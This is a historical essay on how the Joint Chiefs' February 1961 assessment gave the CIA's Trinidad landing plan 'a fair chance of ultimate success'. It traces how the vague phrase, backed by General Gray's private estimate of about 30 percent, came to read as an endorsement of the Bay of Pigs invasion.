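# The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" assessment before the Bay of Pigs invasion

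## The plan to land Cuban exiles and the request for a military opinion

In the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, some 1,500 Cuban exiles whom the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had recruited, armed and trained tried to land on Cuba's south coast and bring down Fidel Castro's government. On 3 February, ten weeks before the landing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services and their chairman) wrote in a paper, the February assessment, that an earlier version of the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, the staff officer behind the paper, later said that he and his colleagues had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), a study of forecasting, the military had privately agreed on a chance of about 30 percent. But the paper looked like an endorsement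 to members of President John F. Kennedy's new administration, according to Bates and Rosenbloom (1998) in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case. The CIA's own inspector general, Kirkpatrick (1961), also called it a favorable evaluation in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*. The questions are how an estimate that leaned toward failure came to count in favor of an invasion, and how much this mistake contributed to the invasion.

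The landing failed within three days. The exile force, Brigade 2506, went ashore on 17 April at the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles west of the site the Chiefs had assessed in February. Two days earlier, exile bombers had destroyed an estimated half of Castro's air force, but Kennedy then called off the strikes meant for the rest. The surviving planes sank or drove away the supply ships, the brigade ran out of ammunition, and the beachhead collapsed on 19 April. Kirkpatrick counted 1,511 men in the brigade. *Bay of Pigs Invasion* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia article, reports that 118 of them died and 1,202 were captured, and also lists four American dead. Cuban losses are much less certain, as the same article gives 176 killed for the regular army but only rough totals, in the thousands, for the militia.

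People who write about the episode give chances sometimes as odds and sometimes as percentages. Odds of 3 to 1 against mean three chances of failure for every one of success, so the probability of success is one in four, or 25 percent. Odds of *a* for and *b* against give a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), so 30 to 70 is 30 percent. A plan with a 30 percent chance is slightly more likely to succeed than one at 3 to 1 against, but it is still more than twice as likely to fail as to succeed.

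### From guerrilla teams to a landing

The project was much smaller at first. In January 1960 CIA planners intended to use fewer than thirty exiles, who would join the underground in Cuba and set off a revolt. The agency had engineered a coup in Guatemala in 1954 with a force of 150, and according to Bates and Rosenbloom, its planners believed that Castro would be no harder to remove.

On 17 March 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a larger program, under which the CIA would assemble an exile political front, broadcast propaganda, build a secret network inside Cuba and train a paramilitary force outside it. The force was still meant for guerrilla warfare, with small teams slipping into the country to organize, train and lead resistance bands of local Cubans. The agency set a target of 300 recruits, asked for $4.4 million and thought it would need six to eight months.

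The resistance bands were the plan's weak point. In June 1960 the CIA told the National Security Council that opposition groups willing to fight had not yet emerged in strength. The first air drop to the underground, in late September, ended with Castro's forces capturing and executing an agent the project had relied on heavily. Meanwhile, Castro's army had reportedly received 30,000 to 40,000 tons of arms from the Soviet bloc. Richard Bissell, the CIA's deputy director for plans, who ran the project, later said there had never been a true organized underground to supply.

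The planners therefore switched from a guerrilla campaign to a landing. On 4 November 1960 CIA headquarters cabled its project officer in Guatemala, where the exiles were training, to keep only 60 men as guerrillas and train the rest as an assault force that would arrive by sea and air. Bissell regarded this as an internal matter and did not consult the president at the time. The change meant that the operation's success or failure would be public, unlike the failure of individual guerrilla teams.

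On 3 November, the day before the cable, the CIA wrote to the Special Group, the interdepartmental committee that oversaw covert operations, that a strike force of up to 3,000 men might be necessary, according to the State Department's *Memorandum, May 24*. Five weeks later the planners proposed to the same committee a landing of 600 to 750 men, who would seize a small area, hold it visibly, and draw opponents of Castro to them, in the hope that a general uprising would follow. General Maxwell Taylor led the committee that investigated the failure for Kennedy, known as the Taylor group. Its *Narrative of the Anti-Castro Cuban Operation Zapata* (1961) reports no evidence that the Special Group ever formally approved this concept, though the Special Group's members encouraged the CIA to continue.

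### Why Washington had to be able to deny it

*The Bay of Pigs Invasion/Playa Girón*, a National Security Archive chronology, records Eisenhower saying at the meeting of 17 March 1960 that "our hand should not show in anything that is done". The CIA's program paper likewise proposed replacing Castro while avoiding "any appearance of U.S. intervention" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2026). The reasons for secrecy were mostly diplomatic. Open American action against a Latin American government without the consent of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body, would damage the United States' standing across the hemisphere. Kennedy later also worried that the Soviet Union might respond by moving on Berlin.

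The Taylor group explained that the rule required Washington to be able to plausibly deny every part of the operation if it came to light. No American forces or individuals could fight. Officials later extended the restriction to air strikes before the landing, because bombers could hardly pass for Cuban defectors' planes flying from Cuba until the brigade held an airstrip there.

More men, more aircraft or help from the US Navy would have improved the brigade's chances, but each would have made American sponsorship harder to deny. Sponsorship was already becoming harder to deny as word of the force spread. At the Special Group's December meeting, someone remarked that the exile force was common knowledge throughout Latin America, and in January 1961 the *New York Times* printed the location and strength of the Guatemalan camp.

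The planners also had not settled what would happen if the landing failed. In the *Memorandum from Barnes to the Special Assistant to the Under Secretary* of 17 January 1961, Tracy Barnes, a senior CIA officer on the project, raised that possibility but set it aside. He wrote that everyone had agreed from the start that nothing should begin unless it was clear that "all steps necessary for success" would be taken if required. Taken literally, this assumed that American forces would rescue the brigade, which the deniability rule forbade.

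### The Trinidad plan

By January the CIA had chosen to land the exiles at Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast near the Escambray mountains, where guerrillas were already fighting Castro. The Joint Staff, the officers who study questions and draft papers for the Joint Chiefs, gave the fullest short description of the plan in annexes to the February assessment. The State Department has since published the assessment as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

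On the day before the landing, exile pilots would bomb Castro's air force, patrol boats, communications, tanks and artillery. That night there would be a feint elsewhere. Before first light, one company would parachute in near the hill that dominated the area while the rest of the brigade came ashore by boat. The men would stay out of the town and occupy four strong points on a perimeter of about 11 miles, covering the roads in. They would clear a small airstrip and make contact with the guerrillas, estimated by the planners at 660 within 25 miles. They would also arm local volunteers, using weapons for 1,500 carried on the ships. The nearest army troops, about 6,000 men, were some 100 miles away, and the invaders planned to slow them by cutting bridges. If Castro's army drove the brigade out of the beachhead, the men were to retreat and carry on as guerrillas.

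The landing alone would not overthrow Castro. The plan's ground force had 826 men, while Castro had an army of 32,000, counting police, and a militia of at least 200,000. A CIA memorandum of 4 January, which the Amark Foundation reproduces in part, ruled out any early attempt to break out of the landing area unless Cubans rose in general revolt or US forces openly intervened. The brigade therefore had to hold out long enough for others to bring down the regime. Bates and Rosenbloom describe what the planners hoped for: exile leaders would fly in and form a provisional government, Washington would recognize it after ten days or two weeks, American aid (though not military aid) would follow, and the regime would crumble.

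Two parts of the plan were weaker than the outline suggests. The Joint Staff described the 826 men as already assembled and in training, but Kirkpatrick's figures put the strike force at 644 on 28 January and 685 on 3 February, and it reached 826 only on 10 March. The officers were probably judging the force at its planned strength. The retreat to the mountains also assumed guerrilla skills that most of the later recruits lacked. About 375 officers and early trainees had received more than thirteen weeks of guerrilla instruction, as the CIA told the Taylor group, but the brigade never trained as a unit for guerrilla warfare.

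### The meetings of 28 January 1961

Kennedy took office on 20 January. He had known of the project since November, when Bissell and Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told him about it in Florida. Kennedy had kept Dulles on from the Eisenhower administration, so the plan's sponsors knew it far better than the men who now had to judge it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, were all new to their posts. Bundy was also dismantling the system of boards and committees through which Eisenhower had handled such questions. General Lyman Lemnitzer chaired the Joint Chiefs, and Gray led the Joint Staff's work on Cuba.

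The Chiefs had been making their own study of how to remove Castro, at first without knowing about the CIA's plan. On 22 January Lemnitzer briefed Rusk, McNamara and other newcomers on possible American actions, in ascending order of involvement. Bates and Rosenbloom, who credit the briefing to Gray, report its message as being that unseating Castro would definitely require United States backing. Five days later the Chiefs told McNamara in a memorandum that the CIA's plan "does not assure the accomplishment of the objective", and that nobody had planned in detail for what to do if it succeeded or proved inadequate. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* quotes this memorandum. One week later the Chiefs gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". The memorandum's main recommendation, an interdepartmental group to draw up one overall plan, seems to have been lost in the change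 of administration.

Gray also attended a meeting on 27 January, described in the *Memorandum from Ambassador Willauer to Rusk, January 27*. Whiting Willauer, a former ambassador who was coordinating Cuban policy for the State Department, had gathered Pentagon and CIA officials to prepare for a White House meeting at ten the next morning.

That meeting was Kennedy's first briefing on the project as president. Vice President Lyndon Johnson, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Dulles, Lemnitzer and Barnes attended. The Defense Department estimated that no course of action then authorized would bring Castro down. The State Department saw grave political dangers in any open military action without the OAS's support. Dulles spoke more hopefully of a covert landing. Without choosing among these views, Kennedy told the CIA to step up its propaganda, sabotage and political work, told the State Department to draft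 a proposal for isolating Castro diplomatically, and ordered the Defense Department to review the CIA's proposals for landing the exiles.

Accounts differ on who was to receive the review. In the Taylor group's narrative, the results were to go promptly to the CIA. In the chronology that the Amark Foundation quotes, the Defense Department was to work with the CIA and report to the president. The difference matters because officers who think they are advising the CIA on how to improve its plan may well write differently than they would for a president deciding whether to go ahead.

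At 2:30 that afternoon, the Joint Chiefs met at the Pentagon with McNamara, Dulles, Rusk and several deputies. McNamara was uneasy and wanted to know whether the CIA's plan was satisfactory. He learned that the Joint Staff already had orders to evaluate it. He also questioned whether such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, said the Cubans could get onto the beach, but the question was how long they could stay. McNamara then proposed telling the CIA at the next meeting that its plan was not good and that the agency needed an alternative, and Lemnitzer agreed.

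The account of this conversation reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* calls for some caution. Naval intelligence officers compiled it for Burke on 5 May 1961. The invasion had failed by then and Burke was sitting on the Taylor group, so the officers had some reason to pick out early signs of military doubt. But the account fits the memorandum of 27 January, which the Chiefs wrote before the invasion, when they had no failure to defend. On this evidence, both the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought poorly of the plan six days before the Chiefs sent McNamara their assessment.

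## How the Joint Staff wrote the assessment

The officers assessing the Trinidad plan had three days. CIA planners briefed them on Tuesday, 31 January 1961. On Friday, 3 February, General Gray briefed the Joint Chiefs on the plan for twenty minutes, and the Chiefs sent their assessment to McNamara the same day. The State Department's published text opens with seventeen short conclusions, followed by the facts in Annex A and the reasoning in Annex B.

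The paper was presented as advice to the CIA. The Chiefs told McNamara that they had evaluated the military portion of the plan and asked his permission to send their findings to Dulles. McNamara agreed in a handwritten note. The Chiefs did not propose sending the findings to the president. Several of the conclusions were suggestions for improving the plan: reviewing how the men would fly to their ships, to avoid giving the operation away; putting the loading under central control; working out how to manage local civilians; and letting the guerrillas fight from outside the beachhead instead of joining the brigade inside it.

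### What the officers had to go on

Nobody at the working level of the Joint Staff knew of the plan before a meeting on 11 January, according to a chronology that the Amark Foundation quotes. How much Gray's officers learned that day is uncertain. In the official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (2011), Walter Poole writes that CIA representatives gave Gray and another general a full briefing, but the Taylor group reported that nobody at the meeting discussed the Trinidad plan as such. The assessment fits the Taylor group's version better. Its drafters recalled that an early outline briefing had left them thinking the exiles would hold a small perimeter in the mountains, where Castro's troops could surround and destroy them fairly easily.

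Everything the officers wrote in Annex B about the exiles' numbers, organization and training came from one detailed briefing on 31 January by the CIA, the plan's sponsor. The CIA had rehearsed it the day before. At the rehearsal, according to the same chronology, again quoted by the Amark Foundation, Colonel Jack Hawkins, the Marine who ran the project's paramilitary staff, and his colleagues rated the likelihood of holding the landing area long enough to bring in a provisional government as "very high". They added that such a government could provide a rationale for open American military action, if Washington wanted to take it.

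The Chiefs warned McNamara that their view of the brigade's fighting quality rested on second- and third-hand reports. They asked for a team of Army, Navy and Air Force officers to inspect the brigade, and a team did so at the end of February. Annex B also reported no sign that anyone had checked the force's combat readiness against a standard list.

Secrecy also limited the assessment. The working group included officers from the Joint Staff's intelligence, operations, logistics and plans directorates and from each of the services. But Poole records that, apart from Gray, only the Chiefs, their deputies and a few directors knew the whole plan. Some of the officers who assessed it probably knew only the part assigned to them.

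Some of what the CIA told the Joint Staff was discouraging. Three of the rifle companies were "theoretically trained" for landing from the sea, but none had practiced a landing, and nobody had scheduled any practice before the operation. The tank crews needed more training. Only 18 of the 826 men had logistics jobs, the brigade had no engineers, and the shipping left no margin for miscalculation.

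The air figures deserved more scrutiny than they got. Gray's officers credited the exiles with 17 B-26 bombers, 15 transport planes, 18 trained pilots and excellent maintenance. They did not point out, in the body of either annex, that there were many more aircraft than pilots. *Record of Paramilitary Action Against the Castro Government of Cuba* (Hawkins, 1961) gives lower numbers, with ten bombers at the end of December and fifteen later. At the turn of the year, it lists only five Cuban bomber pilots whom the CIA considered proficient and six more in training. In January, Hawkins had written of his reservations about the Cuban pilots' ability and motivation, and had recommended hiring Americans to fly alongside them. The Joint Staff's annexes include none of this information.

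The officers also seem to have had little time to check their figures. They put the whole task force at 1,004 men in Annex A and about 1,040 in Annex B, and the ground, sea and air elements they listed add up to 966. The differences had no practical effect.

The officers could study the geography for themselves, and after analyzing the coast they agreed with the CIA that Trinidad was the best place in Cuba for the landing. They also estimated how fast Castro could respond. The nearest army troops were scattered about 100 miles away. A battalion might set out by the night of the landing and begin probing the beachhead the next day. By American standards, a regiment could attack late that same day, but the officers assumed the inexperienced Cubans would need until the second day after the landing to assemble a strong force, and at least two more days to prepare a coordinated attack.

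That allowance for inexperience now looks generous. According to Poole, Castro had concentrated about 20,000 troops, with tanks and artillery, against the brigade by the day after the April landing at the Bay of Pigs. The comparison is rough, since the Bay of Pigs is closer to Havana and has different roads. Still, the timetable, one of the better-founded parts of the assessment, seems to have erred in the brigade's favor.

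### One condition resting on another

In most of its conclusions about the landing, the Joint Staff wrote that something "should be successful" and attached a condition. The air strikes should succeed if they came as a surprise and if the CIA was right about Castro's air defenses. The parachute drop should succeed because opposition to it was highly improbable. The landing from the sea should succeed even against light opposition, but its supply arrangements were "marginal at best" and would be inadequate against "moderate, determined resistance". Once ashore, the brigade should be able to withstand the first attacks, because the Cuban Army had no experience of coordinated offensives.

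These judgments depended on one another. The officers warned that if the bombers lost surprise, Castro could get a few of his own fighters and bombers into the air, and the strikes would not accomplish everything the plan required. They also saw that the CIA's estimate might be wrong, and that if Castro had jets and pilots to fly them, the strikes could fail. Their own list of his aircraft contained no jets, but he had some T-33 jet trainers, which in April helped sink the ship carrying the brigade's entire reserve of ammunition.

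Even when each step of a plan is likely to succeed, the chance that all of them do can be much lower. Suppose that surprise, the air strikes, the parachute drop, the landing from the sea and the defense against the first attacks each had a 90 percent chance of success, given that everything before had gone well. The chance of all five succeeding would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the assessment contains no such calculation. The Chiefs combined the separate judgments in words, as a "favorable assessment" of the likelihood of initial military success, modified by all their specific reservations.

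They were much less hopeful about what came next. Even if local volunteers joined the brigade, they expected the Cuban Army to eventually "reduce the beachhead", meaning overrun it, unless there was a popular uprising or substantial forces followed the brigade in. They could not estimate how long the army would need.

The uprising seems to have been the only possible source of follow-on forces. The operation had to be deniable, which ruled out American troops. The drafters listed the lack of reserves among the plan's defects and noted in Annex B that the CIA had made no provision for help from other Latin American countries. They urged officials to seek a decision on support from the Organization of American States without delay, but nobody had arranged any such support when the Chiefs signed.

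Poole reports that the working group first concluded that the brigade could hold its ground for four days, given complete surprise and total air supremacy. The officers expected the first coordinated Cuban attack at about the same point, so the figure may have marked when the brigade would first be seriously tested rather than when it would collapse. Four days was well short of the ten days or two weeks that the CIA expected to pass before Washington recognized an exile government. In the final paper, the Chiefs included the timetable for the Cuban attack but no figure for how long the brigade could last. They wrote only that the brigade should be able to resist the initial attacks.

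### Popular support as an unknown

Near the end of Annex B, the officers listed the factors behind their overall judgment. They found seven in the invaders' favor: a probably unopposed landing, a probable lack of air opposition, friendly air support, ground suited to a fixed defense, the remoteness of the beachhead, help from guerrillas, and high motivation and morale. The factors against the plan were the lack of reserves, logistic support units and freedom to maneuver. They classed the degree of popular support and the Cuban Army's ability to counterattack as unknown.

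The officers listed seven favorable factors and three unfavorable ones but gave them no weights, and some of the favorable ones were shaky. An unopposed landing and no enemy aircraft were forecasts, and the second depended on the surprise bombing. The officers knew about the men's morale only secondhand. They counted on help from guerrillas a few pages after calling the CIA's plan for using them unsound. The unfavorable factors left out Castro's huge advantage in numbers and the men's complete lack of landing practice. The two unknowns mattered more than any of this because they would decide whether the beachhead survived and, if it did, whether it achieved anything.

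The drafters' statements about popular support varied. In Annex A, they expected that volunteers would "undoubtedly" come forward, in numbers nobody could estimate. In Annex B, they thought many segments of the population would probably support an invasion, especially one that showed some early success. They also thought that even soldiers and militiamen might defect in large numbers if the exile leaders spoke quickly and with one voice. They then warned that a split among those leaders, or the lack of a clear program, could prevent any effective support. Finally, they listed popular support as unknown.

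These statements can be reconciled. The people around Trinidad had some sympathy for the guerrillas in the nearby mountains, and a few hundred local recruits are far short of a national revolt. But the plan needed something close to a national revolt. The Chiefs recognized this in their first conclusion, where they wrote that success depended on the degree of local support and that officials should keep evaluating it until they decided whether to go ahead.

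On 27 January, four days before the briefing, Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, sent Dulles a secret memorandum titled "Is Time on Our Side in Cuba?" The board concluded that it was not. According to the National Security Archive's chronology, as quoted by the Amark Foundation, the board expected Castro to keep losing popular support but thought that his grip on daily life and his increasingly effective security forces would more than make up for the loss. It argued against the view that Cubans were eager to rise against him.

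Kent's board did not know about the invasion, so its analysts had no operation to defend. That makes their opinion more credible, but not knowing about the invasion also limits what the memorandum can prove. Nobody had asked them whether a landing by armed exiles with their own bombers would make Cubans more willing to risk a revolt. People who will not start a revolt may still join one that seems to be winning. The planners were relying on this, but they had no comparable study showing that enough Cubans would join.

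Dulles briefed Kennedy the morning after the memorandum's date. According to Poole's summary, he told the president that Castro's military power was growing rapidly and that popular opposition to him had also greatly increased. Both points are compatible with what Kent's board had written, but the summary does not include the board's conclusion that the regime's controls would outweigh the discontent. Dulles may not have read the memorandum yet. Gray's officers did not cite it, and they did not discuss Castro's police controls in their pages on popular support.

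The same evidence also gave people a reason to hurry, because if Castro was tightening his hold, any attempt to remove him would be harder in six months. Lemnitzer had made this argument to Kennedy on 25 January, according to the State Department, and it is probably why the Chiefs wrote of "timely execution" when they gave the plan a fair chance. A stronger police state also made an uprising less likely, but the assessment included only the argument for speed.

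At least one of the Chiefs doubted that a revolt would succeed. General Thomas White, the head of the Air Force, told his colleagues on 10 January that he saw little hope of a successful popular uprising and that decisive action against Castro would have to come from outside Cuba. After the invasion failed, he told the Taylor group he had felt all along that the operation depended almost entirely on how the Cuban people reacted. Hindsight may have influenced the second statement, and in January White may have been thinking of an uprising without a landing to set it off. Still, he joined in calling the plan's chances fair, when an officer who held both opinions should have rated them as poor.

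### How "fair chance" came to cover more

General Earle Wheeler, the director of the Joint Staff and Gray's superior, suggested the word "fair". Poole writes that when Gray brought him the working group's finding about the four days, Wheeler insisted on an overall evaluation of the prospects, and Gray agreed to "fair". Wheeler wanted more, so Gray also worked out numerical odds, which do not appear in the paper. On 1 February Wheeler gave Lemnitzer a preliminary evaluation that the overall plan was "basically sound". Two days later the Chiefs applied those words only to the scheme of maneuver for securing the beachhead.

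The study differs from page to page on what had a fair chance of success. In the body, the officers divided the brigade's mission into parts. The brigade was to invade Cuba by sea and air, then hold a beachhead long enough to establish a provisional government, rally volunteers and act as a catalyst for uprisings across the island. If Castro's army drove it out, it was to join the guerrillas and fight on. In Annex B, the officers judged that the force should be able to carry out the invasion and, if necessary, the retreat to guerrilla warfare. They were more guarded about holding the beachhead and sparking uprisings. They wrote that this part of the mission depended on popular support and on the political side of the plan, so nobody could definitely assure its success, but they estimated that it had "a fair chance of success".

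In the last of the paper's seventeen conclusions, the Chiefs wrote that timely execution of the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". They had just said that ultimate success would depend on political factors, either a sizeable uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Most readers would take "ultimate success" to mean the fall of Castro, which was the purpose of the operation. On that reading, the paper assesses three outcomes.

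| Outcome | In the discussion (Annex B) | In the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ashore and withstanding the first attacks | The brigade should be able to do it | "Favorable assessment", with reservations |
| Holding on long enough to install a government and spark uprisings | "Fair chance", not definitely assured | No separate judgment |
| Bringing down Castro | No separate judgment | "Fair chance of ultimate success" |

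Holding a beachhead long enough to spark uprisings was easier than overthrowing Castro, because the uprisings might fail. If his fall required a lasting beachhead, its probability was the chance that the beachhead would last and set off revolts, multiplied by the chance that he would then fall. With a 40 percent chance of the first and a 50 percent chance of the second, the result would be 20 percent. Guerrillas who escaped from a lost beachhead might have brought him down years later, which would add something to the total, but the officers didn't estimate that chance. So if "fair" was right for the beachhead, it was probably too generous for the overthrow.

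The drafters may not have intended any change. They could have used "ultimate success" as shorthand for the beachhead and the uprisings together, as opposed to the landing, because the conclusions had to be brief. Nothing in the text suggests that they deliberately tried to make the odds look better. But in the last conclusion, in the same sentence as the "fair chance", they added that the plan could contribute to "the eventual overthrow" of the regime even if it did not immediately achieve "the full results desired". A reader who had not read Annex B would naturally assume that the fair chance was a chance of overthrowing Castro.

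The shorter version also lost a qualification. On 27 January the Chiefs had told McNamara that the CIA's plan did not assure the accomplishment of its objective. Gray's officers kept this point in Annex B, where they said they could not definitely assure success and then immediately gave the plan a fair chance. The two papers are less contradictory than they look, because together they mean that the plan might work but nobody should count on it. The last conclusion keeps only the phrase "Despite the shortcomings", which plays down the defects.

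The Chiefs committed themselves to very little by saying that the operation could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow, since almost any outcome could contribute to a later one. Yet the remark gave a failed landing some value, and they said nothing alongside it about the harm a failed landing might do. The officers had considered that harm in Annex B. If Washington recognized the exile government and the brigade then had to abandon the beachhead, the United States would have to decide whether its prestige required it to intervene openly. The officers advised facing that question at the time of the basic decision to invade. The Chiefs left this advice out of their conclusions, where they stated that the operation "would not necessarily require overt U.S. intervention". In Annex B, that judgment depends on the brigade's ability to escape into the mountains.

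People who later described the assessment simplified it further. Hawkins, writing just over two weeks after the defeat, recorded that the Joint Chiefs had given the Trinidad plan a favorable assessment, although they had used that phrase only for initial military success. Hawkins had helped design the plan and had some interest in showing that the military had approved of it. But people with less at stake also altered the wording. The Taylor group quoted the Chiefs' two summary paragraphs in full, but two paragraphs later described Trinidad as a plan with "a fair chance of success", without the word "ultimate". The State Department, in its summary of the documents, made the fair chance conditional on significant local support developing within the first two days, a condition that is not in the Chiefs' conclusions.

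*Chronology of Document Releases Related to the Formulation of U.S. Foreign Policy* (1997), a guide to declassified records on Cuba, more carefully describes the assessment as "guarded approval" of the plan's individual aspects, with numerous caveats. It identifies the last conclusion as the key words in the document. That conclusion mentions neither the uprising on which success depended nor the likelihood that, without one, the Cuban Army would overrun the beachhead.

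## What the authors meant by "fair chance"

Most of what historians know about the intended meaning of "fair chance" comes from General Gray's memory. Gray spoke to Peter Wyden in 1977, sixteen years after the invasion, for Wyden's book *Bay of Pigs: The Untold Story* (1979). Wyden reported the private odds and, in a footnote that Bates and Rosenbloom quote, Gray's remark that the officers had expected others to take the phrase as "not too good". Wyden wrote that Gray was "still severely troubled" at the time of the interview by his failure to insist on figures, and that Gray thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the key misunderstandings in the project (quoted in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

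Gray recalled that somebody put the plan's chances at about 30 percent in early February 1961, and that the officers expected readers to understand "fair" as expressing doubt. The first claim could be true even if the second is not.

### Who put a number on the plan

Poole gives the fullest account of the number in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history. In his account, Gray and General Wheeler had already settled on the word "fair" when Gray, trying to say what it meant, put the chances of ultimate success at "thirty in favor and seventy against". The usual telling reverses the order, with the military settling on a number and then replacing it with a vaguer phrase.

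Gray had very little time, since Wheeler reported to General Lemnitzer the day after the CIA's detailed briefing. Poole's remark that Wheeler did not cite the odds in that report implies that they already existed. Poole says that Gray "calculated" them but describes no calculation, and in a day Gray could hardly have made more than an informed guess.

It is also unclear what Gray assumed when he guessed 30 percent. The working group had assumed complete surprise and total air supremacy when it found that the brigade could hold out for four days. If Gray did the same, his estimate of the plan's overall chance of success was lower than 30 percent. For instance, if the brigade had a 60 percent chance of getting both and no chance without them, its overall chance would have been 18 percent.

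Poole names only Gray and Wheeler in connection with the odds. He does not describe the five Chiefs discussing a figure or agreeing on one, and a later remark by Admiral Burke makes an agreement unlikely. On 15 March the Chiefs told McNamara that the Zapata plan, which moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, was less likely to succeed than the Trinidad plan it replaced. The next day Kennedy asked Burke about Zapata's chances, and Burke answered about 50 percent. If Burke had agreed in February that Trinidad had a 30 percent chance, he should have given Zapata a lower one. He may have changed his mind, or have been thinking only of the landing. But the simplest explanation is that he had never agreed to 30 percent, and perhaps had never heard of it.

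### How far to trust Gray's memory

Gray was recalling a few days' work sixteen years later, knowing that the invasion had failed disastrously. People who know that a venture failed tend to remember having doubted it. His account also favored him, because it presented a paper that looked like an endorsement as a sound, pessimistic judgment that readers had misunderstood. But he blamed himself for the misunderstanding. If he had only wanted to clear his name, he could have blamed the CIA or the president's advisers instead.

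Poole may not be an independent source for the odds. He may have taken them from Wyden's book, which had been in print for decades when he reworked his manuscript in 2008 and 2009. His preface describes interviews in the 1970s with Lemnitzer, Burke and two other members of the Joint Chiefs, but none with Gray or Wheeler. Wyden could not have settled the matter by asking Wheeler, who died in 1975.

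The records from 1961 do little to clarify what "fair chance" meant. On 4 May, about two weeks after the defeat, Gray wrote a memorandum listing his briefings of the Chiefs. The State Department's editors cite it for the twenty-minute briefing of 3 February and for a meeting on 8 February at which Dulles and the Chiefs discussed the assessment, but neither citation includes odds. The Joint Staff's working group also wrote a report after the invasion, but according to Poole the Chiefs never collectively critiqued what had gone wrong, so a private estimate could easily have gone unmentioned for years.

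In June 1961 Lemnitzer read a draft of the Taylor group's report and objected to any suggestion that the Chiefs had given Zapata a strong chance. He wrote that they had said only that the force could get ashore if it had surprise and control of the air, and that ultimate success would depend on popular support. His own staff had given even the better plan only a 30 percent chance, which would have strengthened his case, but he doesn't mention this in the passages that Poole quotes. Perhaps he didn't know the figure, or perhaps he saw that it would raise the awkward question of why nobody had told the president. His June summary was more cautious than the paper he had signed in February, because it left out the "fair chance."

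Gray's general outlook is better documented than his 30 percent figure. On 19 January, before he had studied the Trinidad plan in detail, he evaluated three military ways to remove Castro for an interdepartmental working group. He concluded that only open American intervention was certain to succeed, and Lemnitzer and Wheeler informally approved that conclusion. Bates and Rosenbloom, relying on Wyden, add that Gray's committee was shocked by how disorganized the CIA planners seemed. An officer with these views could well have given a landing by about 800 exiles a 30 percent chance of success. The figure can reasonably be accepted as Gray's own opinion at the time, but there is no good evidence that it was the position of the Joint Chiefs.

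### Whether "fair" could mean "not too good"

Gray's claim about the word is harder to accept, because the officers' own writing gives some reason to doubt it. In mid-March his working group evaluated a version of the Trinidad plan without the air strikes and the parachute drop. The officers gave it a "fair" chance of seizing its first objectives but a "small chance of ultimate success". So they had a plainer expression for poor odds, and they used it less than six weeks after the February assessment. This shows that "fair" was not the lowest rating they were willing to put on paper, but it doesn't prove that "fair" meant more than 30 percent, since "small" might have meant 10.

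The wording of the February assessment also counts against Gray's reading of "fair" as meaning not too good. The Chiefs wrote that "despite the shortcomings" the plan had a fair chance. "Despite" leads a reader to expect something favorable, so the sentence makes little sense on Gray's reading. In Annex B, the officers wrote that success could not be definitely assured "but" had a fair chance, and the "but" has the same effect.

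Gray may still have been sincere. On a scale of poor, fair, good and excellent, "fair" is the second-lowest grade, and "not too good" describes it accurately. In ordinary speech, however, "a fair chance" of getting a job is a decent one. An officer used to grading units and equipment might have had the first sense in mind without noticing the second. This is a guess about Gray's thinking, but it would explain how he could expect readers to see a warning where the grammar suggested encouragement. Unlike most readers of the conclusions, he had also just spent several days on the plan's defects.

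### What later writers added

Bates and Rosenbloom do not give a number. They write that Gray's committee gave the Chiefs a somewhat pessimistic evaluation and that the Chiefs muted the doubts in their final report. The published record doesn't support this, at least for the written papers. The State Department's editors describe the conclusions in the staff study attached to the Chiefs' memorandum as identical to the Chiefs' own. If anyone softened the staff's view, it probably happened earlier, when Gray took the finding about the four days to Wheeler and came away with the word "fair". The surviving copy of the study is marked as a draft, so it is also possible that the Chiefs changed the conclusions on 3 February and the staff altered its study to match.

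*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* attributes the 30 percent estimate to the Joint Chiefs, and says they agreed on it internally and then hid it from the president behind a vague phrase. The article cites Wyden, but the agreement does not appear in Poole's account, and Burke's answer in March counts against it. If the Chiefs shared a clear estimate and withheld it, they failed in their duty to the president. But they may have had no number to withhold if one brigadier general made a quick estimate at his superior's request and the superior did not pass it on.

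Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) puts the odds at 3 to 1 against, or 25 percent instead of 30. The gap is too small to matter in a one-day estimate remembered after sixteen years. Tetlock also co-wrote *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, so the difference probably reflects loose retelling rather than rival evidence. *Superforecasting* is closer to Poole in attributing the odds to the man who wrote the words rather than to the Chiefs as a body.

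Poole goes a little too far when he treats the paper's "fair chance" as equivalent to odds of 30 to 70 and suggests that McNamara probably missed this. Gray equated the two, and presumably so did Wheeler once he had heard the figure, but nobody has shown that the officers who signed the paper did.

### Why the number stayed out of the paper

Neither Poole nor the assessment explains the omission. Gray's regret that he had not "insisted" on figures suggests that they could have been included, but that he would have had to press for them. Wheeler is the most likely person to have decided against including them, since he asked for the odds and then reported to Lemnitzer without them.

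The best-documented reason for the Chiefs' restraint is that the plan belonged to the CIA. Lemnitzer told the Taylor group that the Chiefs' role was to appraise the plan, offer constructive criticism and help the CIA, not to approve the plan. In 1975 Burke told Poole that the administration had reminded the Chiefs many times that this was not their plan, and that it wanted only their personal opinions on parts of it. The Chiefs had also become wary of speaking outside their field. In late January 1961 the White House had canceled a speech by Burke for straying beyond military subjects.

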